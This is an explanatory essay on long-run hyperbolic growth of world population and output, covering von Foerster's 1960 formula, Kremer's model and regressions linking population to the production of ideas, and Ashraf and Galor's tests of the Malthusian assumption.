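# Hyperbolic long-run growth of population and output as evidence that people produce ideas

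## What hyperbolic growth is and why it bears on where ideas come from

For most of human history, the population's growth rate has risen with its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. World population took about a thousand years to double in the third millennium BC and about forty years in the late twentieth century. World output seems to have followed a similar course. Since about 1960, a number of economists have treated this pattern as a clue to where technical progress comes from. They argue that people produce ideas and that everyone can use an idea once someone has it, so a larger population improves its technology faster, and better technology lets the population grow larger still.

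Many of the population figures in this debate come from a table in the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assembled it from earlier compilations, and it covers one million BC to 1990. Population roughly doubled over each period below, except the one in the top row, which covers three doublings.

| Period | Population (millions) | Years | Average growth per year |
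|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 0.125 to 1 | 700,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3000 to 2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1000 to 500 BC | 50 to 100 | 500 | 0.14% |
| 500 BC to AD 600 | 100 to 200 | 1,100 | 0.06% |
| AD 1000 to 1600 | 265 to 545 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1800 to 1920 | 900 to 1,813 | 120 | 0.58% |
| 1950 to 1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 40 | 1.9% |

The doubling times did not always get shorter. Population doubled in the five centuries before 500 BC and then took eleven centuries to double again. It was 360 million in both 1200 and 1300, and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. So growth tended to accelerate over long stretches, but with reversals that lasted centuries.

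A separate compilation, Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), shows much the same pattern. The population took nearly seven centuries to grow from a quarter of a billion to half a billion, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to grow from 2.5 to 5 billion. The pattern ended when the growth rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963. The rate has since halved, and United Nations projections imply that the next doubling, to about 10 billion, will take roughly a century. Agreement between papers is weaker evidence than it looks because some of them share data. For example, Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population levels from Kremer.

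### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In ordinary speech "exponential" means little more than "fast". The technical meaning is narrower: a quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same, whatever its size. Writing y for the quantity and s for the rate, the equation is

dy/dt = s·y

A population that grows at 0.1% a year doubles every 693 years, whether it starts at a thousand people or a billion. Exponential growth therefore has a fixed doubling time, but the doubling times in the table above are far from constant.

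Hyperbolic growth needs one more number, B:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of y. At B = 0 the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential again. At B = 1 a population twice as large grows twice as fast, and at B = 0.5 it grows about 1.4 times as fast.

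If y starts at y₀, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression inside the brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. When B is above 0, it reaches zero at the date

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

A positive number close to zero becomes very large when raised to a negative power, so y passes any given finite value before the date t_c, which is called the finite-time singularity.

Under hyperbolic growth, a population can double endlessly within a limited time. Suppose 100 million people are growing at 0.1% a year, with B = 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. They reach 200 million after 500 years, compared with 693 years at a constant rate. The next doubling takes 250 years, the one after that 125, then 62.5. The total never passes 1,000 years, however many doublings are added. After ten doublings, the population is 102 billion and less than one year of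 the 1,000 remains. At a constant 0.1%, it would be 272 million after the full 1,000 years.

In *Doomsday*, the paper that introduced this equation to the study of human population, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) expressed the same property in terms of the time left before the singularity. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time is a fixed share of that time, one half when B = 1.

Smaller positive values of B delay the singularity but don't prevent it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes a little over three times as long as the first. Some writers call growth "hyperbolic" only when B = 1 and others whenever B is above 0, which has caused confusion. In a comment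 on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman argued that what matters is whether B exceeds 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity.

Accelerating growth does not have to be hyperbolic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works through the case in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The curve eventually outgrows every exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time, because the sum of that series has no upper limit. Roodman points out that Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, which Kremer adapted, also has solutions that accelerate without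 ever reaching infinity. Falling doubling times in the historical record are therefore evidence for acceleration in general. To favour the hyperbolic equation, the record must also fit it more closely than it fits similar equations.

Population and output can't become infinite, so a hyperbolic equation must stop describing the world before the date of its singularity. Von Foerster and his colleagues dated the singularity in their equation to Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably in jest. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but fails later, when a limit that was negligible at first becomes dominant. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret the singularity in population and output as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. On either interpretation, a hyperbola that fits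 the past ten thousand years well can still be a bad forecast of the next fifty.

### Why the growth rate would depend on numbers at all

A population can grow exponentially if people only have children and die at constant rates. If two islands with no contact each have a million inhabitants and grow at 0.1% a year, their combined population also grows at 0.1% a year. Building a bridge between them wouldn't change that, as long as births and deaths per head stayed the same.

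Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the two million people connected by the bridge grow at 0.2%, twice the rate of either island alone. So the islanders must pass something to each other that makes each of them better at surviving or raising children, and there must be more of it when there are more of them. Von Foerster and colleagues explain this in terms of communication. For fruit flies in a milk bottle or bacteria in a dish, more neighbours mean more competition for food, and growth slows as the container fills. Creatures that can talk may instead form coalitions against their environment, and a larger coalition may be more capable.

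Most animal populations grow as the fruit flies did, so the fact that the human growth rate rose with population for thousands of years needs an explanation. The coalition argument leaves open what people pass to one another. The economists' answer is ideas, and their explanation needs two more concepts, one about ideas and one about land.

### Ideas, land and output

An idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A plough is rival because only one farmer can use it at a time, but every farmer alive can use the knowledge of how to make one. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's image of the man who "lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me".

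Inventing something takes the same effort however many people later use it. If each person has the same small chance of making a useful invention, a population ten times as large makes ten times as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. With a rival good, the tenfold output would be divided among ten times as many users, and nobody would be better off. Kremer builds his model on this reasoning. He allows for inventions spreading slowly, since fire, iron tools and the domestic dog could all spread across continents given enough centuries.

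This explains why more people might mean faster technical progress. To explain why faster progress should show up in population figures, the argument relies on the Malthusian limit, named after Thomas Malthus, who wrote on population at the end of the eighteenth century. Land is roughly fixed, so each additional farmer adds less to the harvest than the last. When income per person is above a certain level, births exceed deaths and the population grows, which leaves less land per person and lowers income. Below that level, the population shrinks and income recovers. A better seed or tool makes people richer only until the population has grown enough to bring income back to where it began. The level need not be bare subsistence, and it can differ between countries depending on how strongly custom and policy encourage having children.

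If the world worked that way, we can use population to gauge technology. Nobody can measure the stock of useful knowledge in 2000 BC, but the number of people the land supported gives an indication of it. This method fails once richer people begin to have fewer children, because better technology then raises incomes rather than population.

For the modern period, economists therefore prefer gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. In the series Roodman uses, GWP rose about 46,000-fold, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Population grew about 2,000-fold over that time, and income per person about 23-fold.

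The early GWP figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so GWP growth before then mostly reflects population growth. Accelerating GWP is therefore not independent evidence of accelerating population, except in the last two centuries or so.

### Three premises

Hyperbolic growth is evidence that people produce ideas only if the acceleration is real, it is one continuing process, and the number of people drives it. Each premise could be true even if the next is false, and different evidence bears on each.

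The evidence for the acceleration depends on population estimates, which come from censuses and other written records for roughly the last two thousand years and from archaeology before that. The broad pattern of acceleration appears sound. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, against about 2% in the early 1960s. Errors in the early estimates would have to be implausibly large to close that gap.

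It is much easier to doubt that this acceleration was one continuing process. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the economic growth rate tended to rise all the way from the start of farming to the twentieth century. The alternative is that growth was exponential within each era, at a steady rate among foragers, a faster steady rate among farmers and a faster one again with industry. The two patterns can look alike over the long run, so the evidence that matters is whether growth sped up within an era, and in particular among farmers long before there were factories.

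Kremer finds that population growth accelerated within the farming era, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But this result depends on his figure of 170 million people in the year 1. If we instead use 300 million, the midpoint of the range given by John Durand, another of his sources, the two rates become about 0.043% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears.

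The premise that the number of people drives the process is the one that directly concerns ideas, and no curve of world population can establish it. Population and technology rose together, so the same curve could have arisen if inventions led to further inventions regardless of how many people were alive. Kremer acknowledges this but rejects that alternative, partly because it would have required technology to speed up after 1945 far more than it did.

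His other evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World, leaving populations of very different sizes to invent on their own for some ten thousand years. If larger populations produce more ideas, they should have ended up with better technology.

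## The theory that more people make more ideas

The argument that larger populations invent more predates attempts to test it on world population by nearly three centuries. In *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, the economist Julian Simon (1980) traced it to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" is more likely to be found among four million people than among 400. By this reasoning, useful ideas depend on rare people, and a larger population has more of them.

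Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, gave two reasons why knowledge might grow faster than population. People in a dense population stimulate one another, and a discovery in one field often helps another, as when physics helps biology. According to Simon, Kuznets also discounted the worry that discoveries would run short, because the universe is vast compared with what people know about it. Milton Friedman, who commented on the paper when it came out, did not accept that more people meant faster growth in productivity.

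The demographer Ansley Coale didn't accept the theory either. In a 1971 letter that Simon quotes, he objected that history offers too many counterexamples. Renaissance Florence had no more people than Trenton, New Jersey, yet Coale thought one could plausibly argue that Florence had done more for modern civilisation in a few centuries than the United States had. His examples show that communities differ enormously in how much each person contributes, but they don't test the theory, which is about what happens when other things are equal. The relevant comparison is between Florence and the same city with half as many people.

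Simon took a different objection more seriously. If people think alike, an extra inventor may only repeat what others would have found anyway, and patent disputes suggest that this happens often. His answer drew on the economist Fritz Machlup, who had pointed out that each new idea can combine with all the existing ones. The number of possible combinations then grows faster than the number of people looking for them, so duplication becomes less of a problem as knowledge accumulates. This is a plausibility argument without measurements behind it, and Simon doubted that it would persuade most readers.

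In the 1980s and 1990s, economists built technical change into their models of growth, and Paul Romer's 1990 paper made nonrivalry central to the subject. These models usually imply that technical progress is faster in a larger population. Kremer observed that growth theorists tended to dismiss this implication as an embarrassment, because populous countries don't generally grow faster. He proposed looking for it in world history instead.

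### Kremer's simple model

Kremer's model has three parts, which describe output, population and technology. For output, he writes

Y = A·P^(1−ℓ)

where Y is output, A the level of technology and P population. The land share ℓ is the weight in production of inputs that nobody can increase, such as land. Kremer sets the quantity of land at one, so it drops out of the equation. He considers a third a generous estimate of ℓ, since landlords usually take less than half of the crop when they let land for a share of it, and even very poor economies have some work besides farming. At ℓ = 1/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%. Dividing by P gives income per person:

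Y/P = A·P^(−ℓ)

With technology unchanged, a doubled population therefore has 21% less income per person.

Next comes the Malthusian limit. Let w be the income per person at which births equal deaths. Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once until income is at that level, so A·P^(−ℓ) = w. Solving for P gives the number of people whom a given technology can support:

P = (A/w)^(1/ℓ)

At ℓ = 1/3, doubling A supports eight times as many people. For small changes, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In terms of growth rates,

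(dP/dt)/P = (1/ℓ)·(dA/dt)/A

For technology, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. He also assumes that inventions improve technology in proportion to its existing level, as they would if each new tool made all work 1% more productive. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = g·P

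Putting this into the equation for population growth gives the result:

(dP/dt)/P = (g/ℓ)·P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1 and s = g/ℓ. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed an equation of this type and fitted it to the data, whereas Kremer derives it from assumptions about farming, births and invention. At ℓ = 1/3, a population growing at 0.1% a year improves its technology by about 0.033% a year.

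The result depends on both the Malthusian and research assumptions. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of P, the Malthusian equation would still hold, but population would grow exponentially rather than hyperbolically.

### Why growth can accelerate when ideas get harder to find

The simple model has an awkward implication for recent history. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, it should have risen strongly after 1945, when population grew faster than ever before. Measured productivity growth stayed roughly constant or fell. Charles Jones therefore proposed a more general research equation in 1992, which Kremer adopted:

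dA/dt = g·P^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ (psi) measures how strongly the output of ideas rises with the number of people. It is 1 if twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Duplicated effort would push it below 1, while the closer contact Kuznets described would push it above 1.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the creation of new technology. At φ = 1, the equation has the same form as in the simple model. At φ = 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, regardless of how much already exists. Below 0, each addition is harder to make than the last. Economists often describe any value below 1 as "ideas getting harder to find", because a constant number of people then cannot keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate.

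Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·P^ψ·A^(φ−1). The Malthusian condition gives A = w·P^ℓ, which we can use to replace A. Population then grows at the rate

(dP/dt)/P = (g/ℓ)·w^(φ−1)·P^(ψ − ℓ(1−φ))

Everything before the last term is constant, so the scale effect is

B = ψ − ℓ(1−φ)

Growth accelerates whenever ψ is greater than ℓ(1−φ), which can be true even if φ is well below 1. For example, if ψ = 1, φ = 0 and ℓ = 1/3, doubling the population doubles the number of inventors, so they add twice as much to technology each year. But technology had to rise by only 26% to support the extra people. Adding twice as much to a base 26% larger makes technology's growth rate 1.59 times what it was. Ideas have become harder to find, in the sense that each person now adds a smaller percentage to technology, but the increase in population more than makes up for it.

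The land share matters a great deal because it determines how much technology must improve before population can double. Kremer also considers a version in which people can accumulate capital, which lowers the land share to perhaps 0.1. The table gives B for both land shares, with ψ = 1 throughout.

| φ | B at ℓ = 1/3 | B at ℓ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
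| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The value of −2.1 in the bottom row comes from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research effort the United States needed to keep productivity growing between 1930 and 2015. Roodman uses their work to ask whether falling returns to research rule out accelerating growth. At a land share of 0.1 they clearly don't, but at one third they narrowly do, and population growth would decline very slowly. An estimate from twentieth-century American laboratories may not apply well to Bronze Age farmers. Still, the table shows that acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, compared with how much a given improvement in technology increases the population.

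Roodman reaches a similar conclusion with a larger model, in which people, capital, skills and technology all grow through reinvested output. With a weight of 0.1 for natural resources, a constant level of output is unstable in his model as long as φ_A, his notation for φ − 1, is above −9. When he reworks the American figures, he gets a φ_A of about −3.

### Estimating ψ and φ

We can estimate B from the population record, but many combinations of ψ and φ give the same B. Kremer needed another equation to separate ψ from φ, and he took it from the modern period at the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas.

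In rich countries today, better technology no longer leads to faster population growth. Suppose population grows at a steady rate n for reasons unrelated to technology, and let a be the growth rate of technology. According to the research equation, a stays constant only if P^ψ grows exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which requires

a = ψ·n/(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, steady technical progress therefore requires a growing population, and its rate depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. The same research equation can fit both periods. In the Malthusian period, better technology raised population growth, which raised technical progress further, so growth kept accelerating. Once population growth stops responding to better technology, technical progress can settle at a constant rate.

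Kremer takes technology to grow at 2% a year and population at 1%, so the modern condition becomes

ψ = 2(1−φ)

For the Malthusian period, he takes population growth to have been roughly proportional to population, so B = 1. With a land share of a third,

ψ − (1−φ)/3 = 1

Replacing ψ with 2(1−φ) gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so 1−φ = 3/5. The solution is φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

With these values, doubling the number of people multiplies the yearly output of ideas by 2.3. Doubling the level of technology raises the yearly addition to it by only about a third, so technology's growth rate falls by about a third. Existing knowledge helps inventors, but not enough to sustain steady growth without more people.

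The value of φ is sensitive to the modern growth rate of technology. If that rate is 1% a year instead of 2%, the same two equations give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, so existing knowledge hinders inventors instead of helping them. The method also assumes that modern growth has settled at its long-run rate and that ψ and φ have stayed the same since prehistory. The population growth rate of 1% is for the economies where research is most productive, while the estimate of B comes from the whole world.

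The finding about ψ is more robust. If B is 1, then ψ = 1 + ℓ(1−φ), which is at least 1 for any φ up to 1. So if population's long-run growth rate was proportional to its size, and φ is no higher than 1, the number of new ideas must have risen at least in proportion to the number of people. Kremer argues separately against values of φ above 1.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, population and technology also raise each other. But as Roodman presents the model, their growth rates depend on the logarithms of their levels.

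A stripped-down version shows why this matters. Keep Kremer's Malthusian condition, but let technology grow at the rate k·ln P instead of g·P, where k is a constant. Since (dP/dt)/P is the same as the rate of change of ln P,

d(ln P)/dt = (k/ℓ)·ln P

The logarithm of population now grows exponentially:

ln P(t) = ln P₀·e^(kt/ℓ)

Population grows as the exponential of an exponential (double-exponential growth), so it is finite at every date. Ord works through this case, in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate.

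The difference from Kremer's model is small at first but becomes enormous. Suppose a population is growing at 0.1% a year, and its next doubling raises the rate to 0.2% in both models. After ten doublings, it grows at 1.1% a year in Lee's version and 102% in Kremer's.

Kremer acknowledges that he and Lee both chose their equations partly because they were easy to work with. So although the theory that people produce ideas implies that growth should accelerate, it doesn't by itself imply a singularity.

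Lee also gave a different reason why population matters, following Ester Boserup, an economist who argued that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow what the old ones can support. On that view, population growth creates a need for better technology, whereas for Kuznets and Simon it supplies more inventors. Kremer objects that people should feel less need to invent as they get richer, so rising income should have slowed technical change. He points out that income and the rate of technical change instead rose together over most of history.

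### Why the theory concerns the world and not single countries

The population that matters for a place's technological progress is everyone whose ideas can reach it, however slowly. For most places in the Old World, that included people across most of the Old World. Kremer's equation therefore does not imply that countries with more people progress faster. He gives the example of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had more people than Belgium but was less advanced. Belgians have access to the inventions of at least as many people as Zaireans do, and Belgium is rich because its people have the education and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere.

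China and India are harder to explain, since they were populous for centuries yet produced little research in modern times. Kremer responds by letting research productivity rise with income. If a country's population grows for an unrelated reason, such as a policy encouraging large families, each person has less land and a lower income, and so invents less. Total invention could then fall even though there are more potential inventors. With a land share of a third, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In an economy with capital, where land has a share of 0.1 and labour 0.6, it would have to rise faster than the seventh power.

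A comparison of countries at one moment could show populous countries inventing less, without contradicting the theory. Over long periods, however, population in Kremer's model grows because technology has improved, while income per person stays at the Malthusian level. People in a larger population are then no poorer than their ancestors and have no reason to be less inventive. Wars, governments and customs can still make one country or century far more productive than another, but Kremer expects these differences to average out over thousands of years, provided they are unrelated to population.

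This reply protects the theory from some apparent counterexamples but also makes it harder to test. If ideas spread everywhere, the whole world is a single case, and the only others are the few places that lost contact with the rest.

### Did better technology make people more numerous or richer?

Kremer assumes the Malthusian half of his model, but the derivation above would fail if better technology had made people richer instead of more numerous. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this assumption by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but not higher incomes.

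Comparing technology with population density wouldn't be enough, because dense populations may also have invented more, as the other half of Kremer's model implies. Ashraf and Galor therefore needed differences in technology that population in those years could not have caused. They used the number of years since most people in a country had taken up farming. Societies that farmed early could support people who didn't produce food, which gave them a head start in writing, metalworking and other techniques.

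Some hidden advantage might have led a society both to farm early and to have a dense population later. To deal with this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. Regions with more of these species began farming earlier. By the year 1, crops and livestock had spread far beyond their places of origin, so they assume that the original number of species affected later population only through when farming began.

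Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.09% higher population density in 1500, after allowing for soil, latitude, access to water and continent. The estimate was 2.08% in the 96 countries with enough data to use the wild species to isolate the effect of early farming. The estimates for the years 1 and 1000 were larger still.

Income data exist for far fewer countries. For those countries, the table gives the percentage difference in density and in income per person that was associated with a 1% longer history of farming.

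| Year | Countries | Population density | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34% | 0.16% |

All three effects on density are statistically significant, and none of the effects on income are. Better land shows the same pattern. In 1500, land that was 1% more productive supported 0.58% more people but gave them only 0.04% more income.

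A statistically insignificant effect need not be zero, especially in a sample of about thirty countries. The margin of error for the effect on income in 1500 runs from roughly −0.1% to 0.4%. But Kremer's argument can still hold if the effect on income is small. Output per square kilometre is population density multiplied by income per person, so the central estimates imply that about nine-tenths of the extra output in 1500 supported more people. Even at the upper end of the margin for income, the share would be about three-quarters. Population would then somewhat understate the growth of technology but still follow it.

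Migration is another possible explanation. If workers moved freely to wherever wages were highest, advanced regions would fill up until incomes were equal everywhere, even if income had no effect on births or deaths. But then better technology in one region should raise incomes in all of them. To test this, Ashraf and Galor looked at changes over time, scoring each country's technology on a simple scale covering farming, transport, communications and industry. Countries whose scores rose more between 1000 BC and the year 1 had more population growth over the following thousand years, but no detectable gain in income. Average income across the countries also didn't rise over that period, although the migration theory predicts that it should have. This last result comes from just 26 countries.

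Ashraf and Galor also found that in 1500, population was denser in countries closer to one of eight leading cities, including London, Cairo and Peking, while income per person was hardly related to that distance. This fits Kremer's assumption that ideas spread and that the places they reach become more populous.

The evidence on income is less certain than the evidence on density. An earlier study by Louis Putterman found that countries with a longer history of farming had higher incomes in 1500. Ashraf and Galor report that this relationship disappears once they control for differences between continents, and they call it spurious. But if early farming made whole continents richer, controlling for continents would also remove part of a real effect. Repeating the analysis with wild species might have helped settle the question, but Ashraf and Galor had income data for too few countries to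 do so.

The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and Ashraf and Galor recognise that their test would be invalid if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence. They note that his estimates vary a good deal between countries. They also repeated the analysis with less weight on countries with identical figures, and the estimate for 1500 barely changed, from 0.16% to 0.17%. This reweighting reduces the influence of identical guesses, but it can't correct wrong guesses that differ from one another.

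The population figures come from the same atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that Kremer used, and they have drawn stronger criticism. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. Random errors would mostly make the relationship between technology and density harder to detect. It would be worse if McEvedy and Jones had guessed that a country was populous because they knew its farming was advanced, since the figures would then show a Malthusian pattern even if none had existed.

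## Fits to world population by von Foerster and Kremer

In its simplest form, the theory implies that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population. Von Foerster and colleagues, who were electrical engineers, reported that relationship 33 years before Kremer derived it. Their argument about coalitions suggested that growth should rise with population but not how steeply, so they estimated the exponent from the data.

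### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and discarded any that looked like copies of one another. (According to a note, the calculation itself leaves out 1958.) They then chose the constants that made the squared misses as small as possible, which gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. The root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average miss that counts large misses more heavily, was about 7%. In the notation of the hyperbolic equation, B is 1/0.99, or 1.01, so growth was almost exactly proportional to population.

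For 1958, 68.87 years before the singularity, the formula gives 179 billion / 68.87^0.99, or 2.71 billion people. That is 7% below the figure of about 2.91 billion implied by Kremer's table. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million, while the table gives 170 million.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Kremer's table (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 | −44% |
| 400 | 118 | 190 | −38% |
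| 1000 | 187 | 265 | −29% |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 | −15% |
| 1650 | 504 | 545 | −8% |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 | −7% |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 | −9% |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 | −8% |

The formula fits reasonably well from about 1650 but poorly before 1500. A single error of 44% among 24 estimates would bring the root-mean-square deviation to about 9%, above the 7% that von Foerster and colleagues found, so they must have used lower early figures than Kremer's. Their 7% measures how closely the curve follows the estimates they chose, and other compilers put ancient population much higher.

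They also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's table, but dates the first human to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

They were more confident about the future. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins assume that the equation holds until the singularity. Even if it does, the date is hard to estimate precisely, because a later date with a higher exponent can fit the same data about as well. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, cites an example from Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000. When they set the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting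 exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14.

The paper drew many letters to *Science*, and its authors replied in 1962. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups, in *Papers on World Population*, includes his own 1987 note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, since Kremer's population figures are above the formula by 12% for 1980 and 6% for 1990, even though the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s.

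*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) recounts that critics also objected that the formula had no model behind it and was suspiciously simple. Kremer's theory supplies a model, and his statistical work tests the relationship in a different way.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer asks directly whether population grew faster when it was larger. His table divides the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods. For each one, he takes the population at the start and the average growth rate until the next date, and fits a straight line through the 37 points. If technical progress had nothing to do with population, the line should be flat and lie above zero. If his simple model is right, it should slope upwards from zero. The result is

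growth (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

The standard error of the slope, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.026, so the slope is about twenty standard errors from zero. The R² is 0.92, so the line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

In 1920, for example, the world had 1.813 billion people, so predicted growth was 0.524 × 1.813 − 0.002 = 0.95% a year. Growth actually averaged 0.92% a year in the 1920s. The line also agrees closely with the 1960 formula. At a population of one billion, the line gives growth of 0.522% a year and the formula gives 0.525%.

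Other dates show where the line works and where it doesn't.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.001% | 0.069% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.024% | 0.139% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.087% | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.137% | 0.189% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.220% | 0.249% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1920 | 1,813 | 0.95% | 0.92% |
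| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The predictions for the years 1 to 1960 are roughly right, except in the centuries of war and plague. By 1980 growth had fallen well below the predicted rate. *Models of the World human population growth*, a 2009 critical analysis, likewise finds that the growth rate rose linearly with population, peaked at 2.1% near three billion people, and then fell.

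The early predictions are much worse. Growth after 4000 BC was about fifty times the predicted rate, but this hardly affects the R² because an error of 0.07 percentage points is tiny beside modern growth rates of up to 2%. The high R² mainly shows that the line fits the last few centuries.

Kremer repeats the exercise with different periods, sources and regions. In the weighted versions, longer periods count for more, because good and bad years have more time to cancel out.

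| Data | Periods | Slope (standard error) | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 | 0.92 |
| Full sample, weighted | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.000 | 0.62 |
| After 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 | 0.91 |
| After 200 BC, weighted | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 | 0.79 |
| Equal periods from 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 (0.16) | −0.190 | 0.85 |
| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 (0.062) | −0.194 | 0.98 |
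| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 (0.030) | 0.017 | 0.98 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 (0.058) | −0.060 | 0.82 |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 (0.32) | 0.080 | 0.55 |
| China | 22 | 1.21 (0.41) | 0.021 | 0.30 |
| India | 22 | 4.08 (0.48) | −0.275 | 0.78 |

The slope is positive and statistically significant in every row. It is about twice as steep for the equal periods, which last about 200 years each, because the regression uses only the population at the start of each period and growth speeds up during it. Population rose almost sixfold between 1800 and 1990, for instance.

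The estimates by John Durand, Edward Deevey and Colin Clark give some protection against any one compiler's errors. But they are not fully independent of Kremer's own data, because his figures before 10,000 BC come from Deevey. Durand's data also provide only five points.

The regional results are harder to interpret. If ideas spread across the whole Old World, growth in India should depend on everyone's inventions, not just Indians'. A region with a steady sixth of the world's people would then show a slope six times the world's. India's slope is about eight times the world's, Europe's three times and China's a little over twice. Because the regional populations mostly rose together, these regressions can't separate the effect of a region's own inventors from the effect of inventors elsewhere.

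Fitting a straight line means setting B to 1. Kremer also estimates B, by fitting the population growth rate to a constant plus a multiple of population raised to the power B. His weighted estimate is 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the full sample and 1.22 (standard error 0.11) for a sample ending in 1960, which he tries because falling birth rates may have held down growth in the last two periods. The unweighted estimates range from 0.91 to 1.43. Kremer warns that a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well, but all his estimates are far from zero, the value for exponential growth. They support his earlier assumption that B was about 1 before the modern slowdown.

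### Weak points in the regressions

Standard errors are reliable only if the residuals are independent, but in these data residuals of the same sign tend to follow one another. The usual check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when residuals are independent and falls towards 0 as they cluster. It is 1.10 for the full sample and 0.84 for the weighted version, so the standard error probably understates the uncertainty in the slope. Roodman later criticised Kremer's treatment of random shocks and built a model to replace it.

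Two quantities that both rise over time can appear related by accident. Kremer therefore tests whether the errors of the fit tend to return to zero, as they should if the relationship is real. The fit narrowly passes at the 1% level, with a test statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23.

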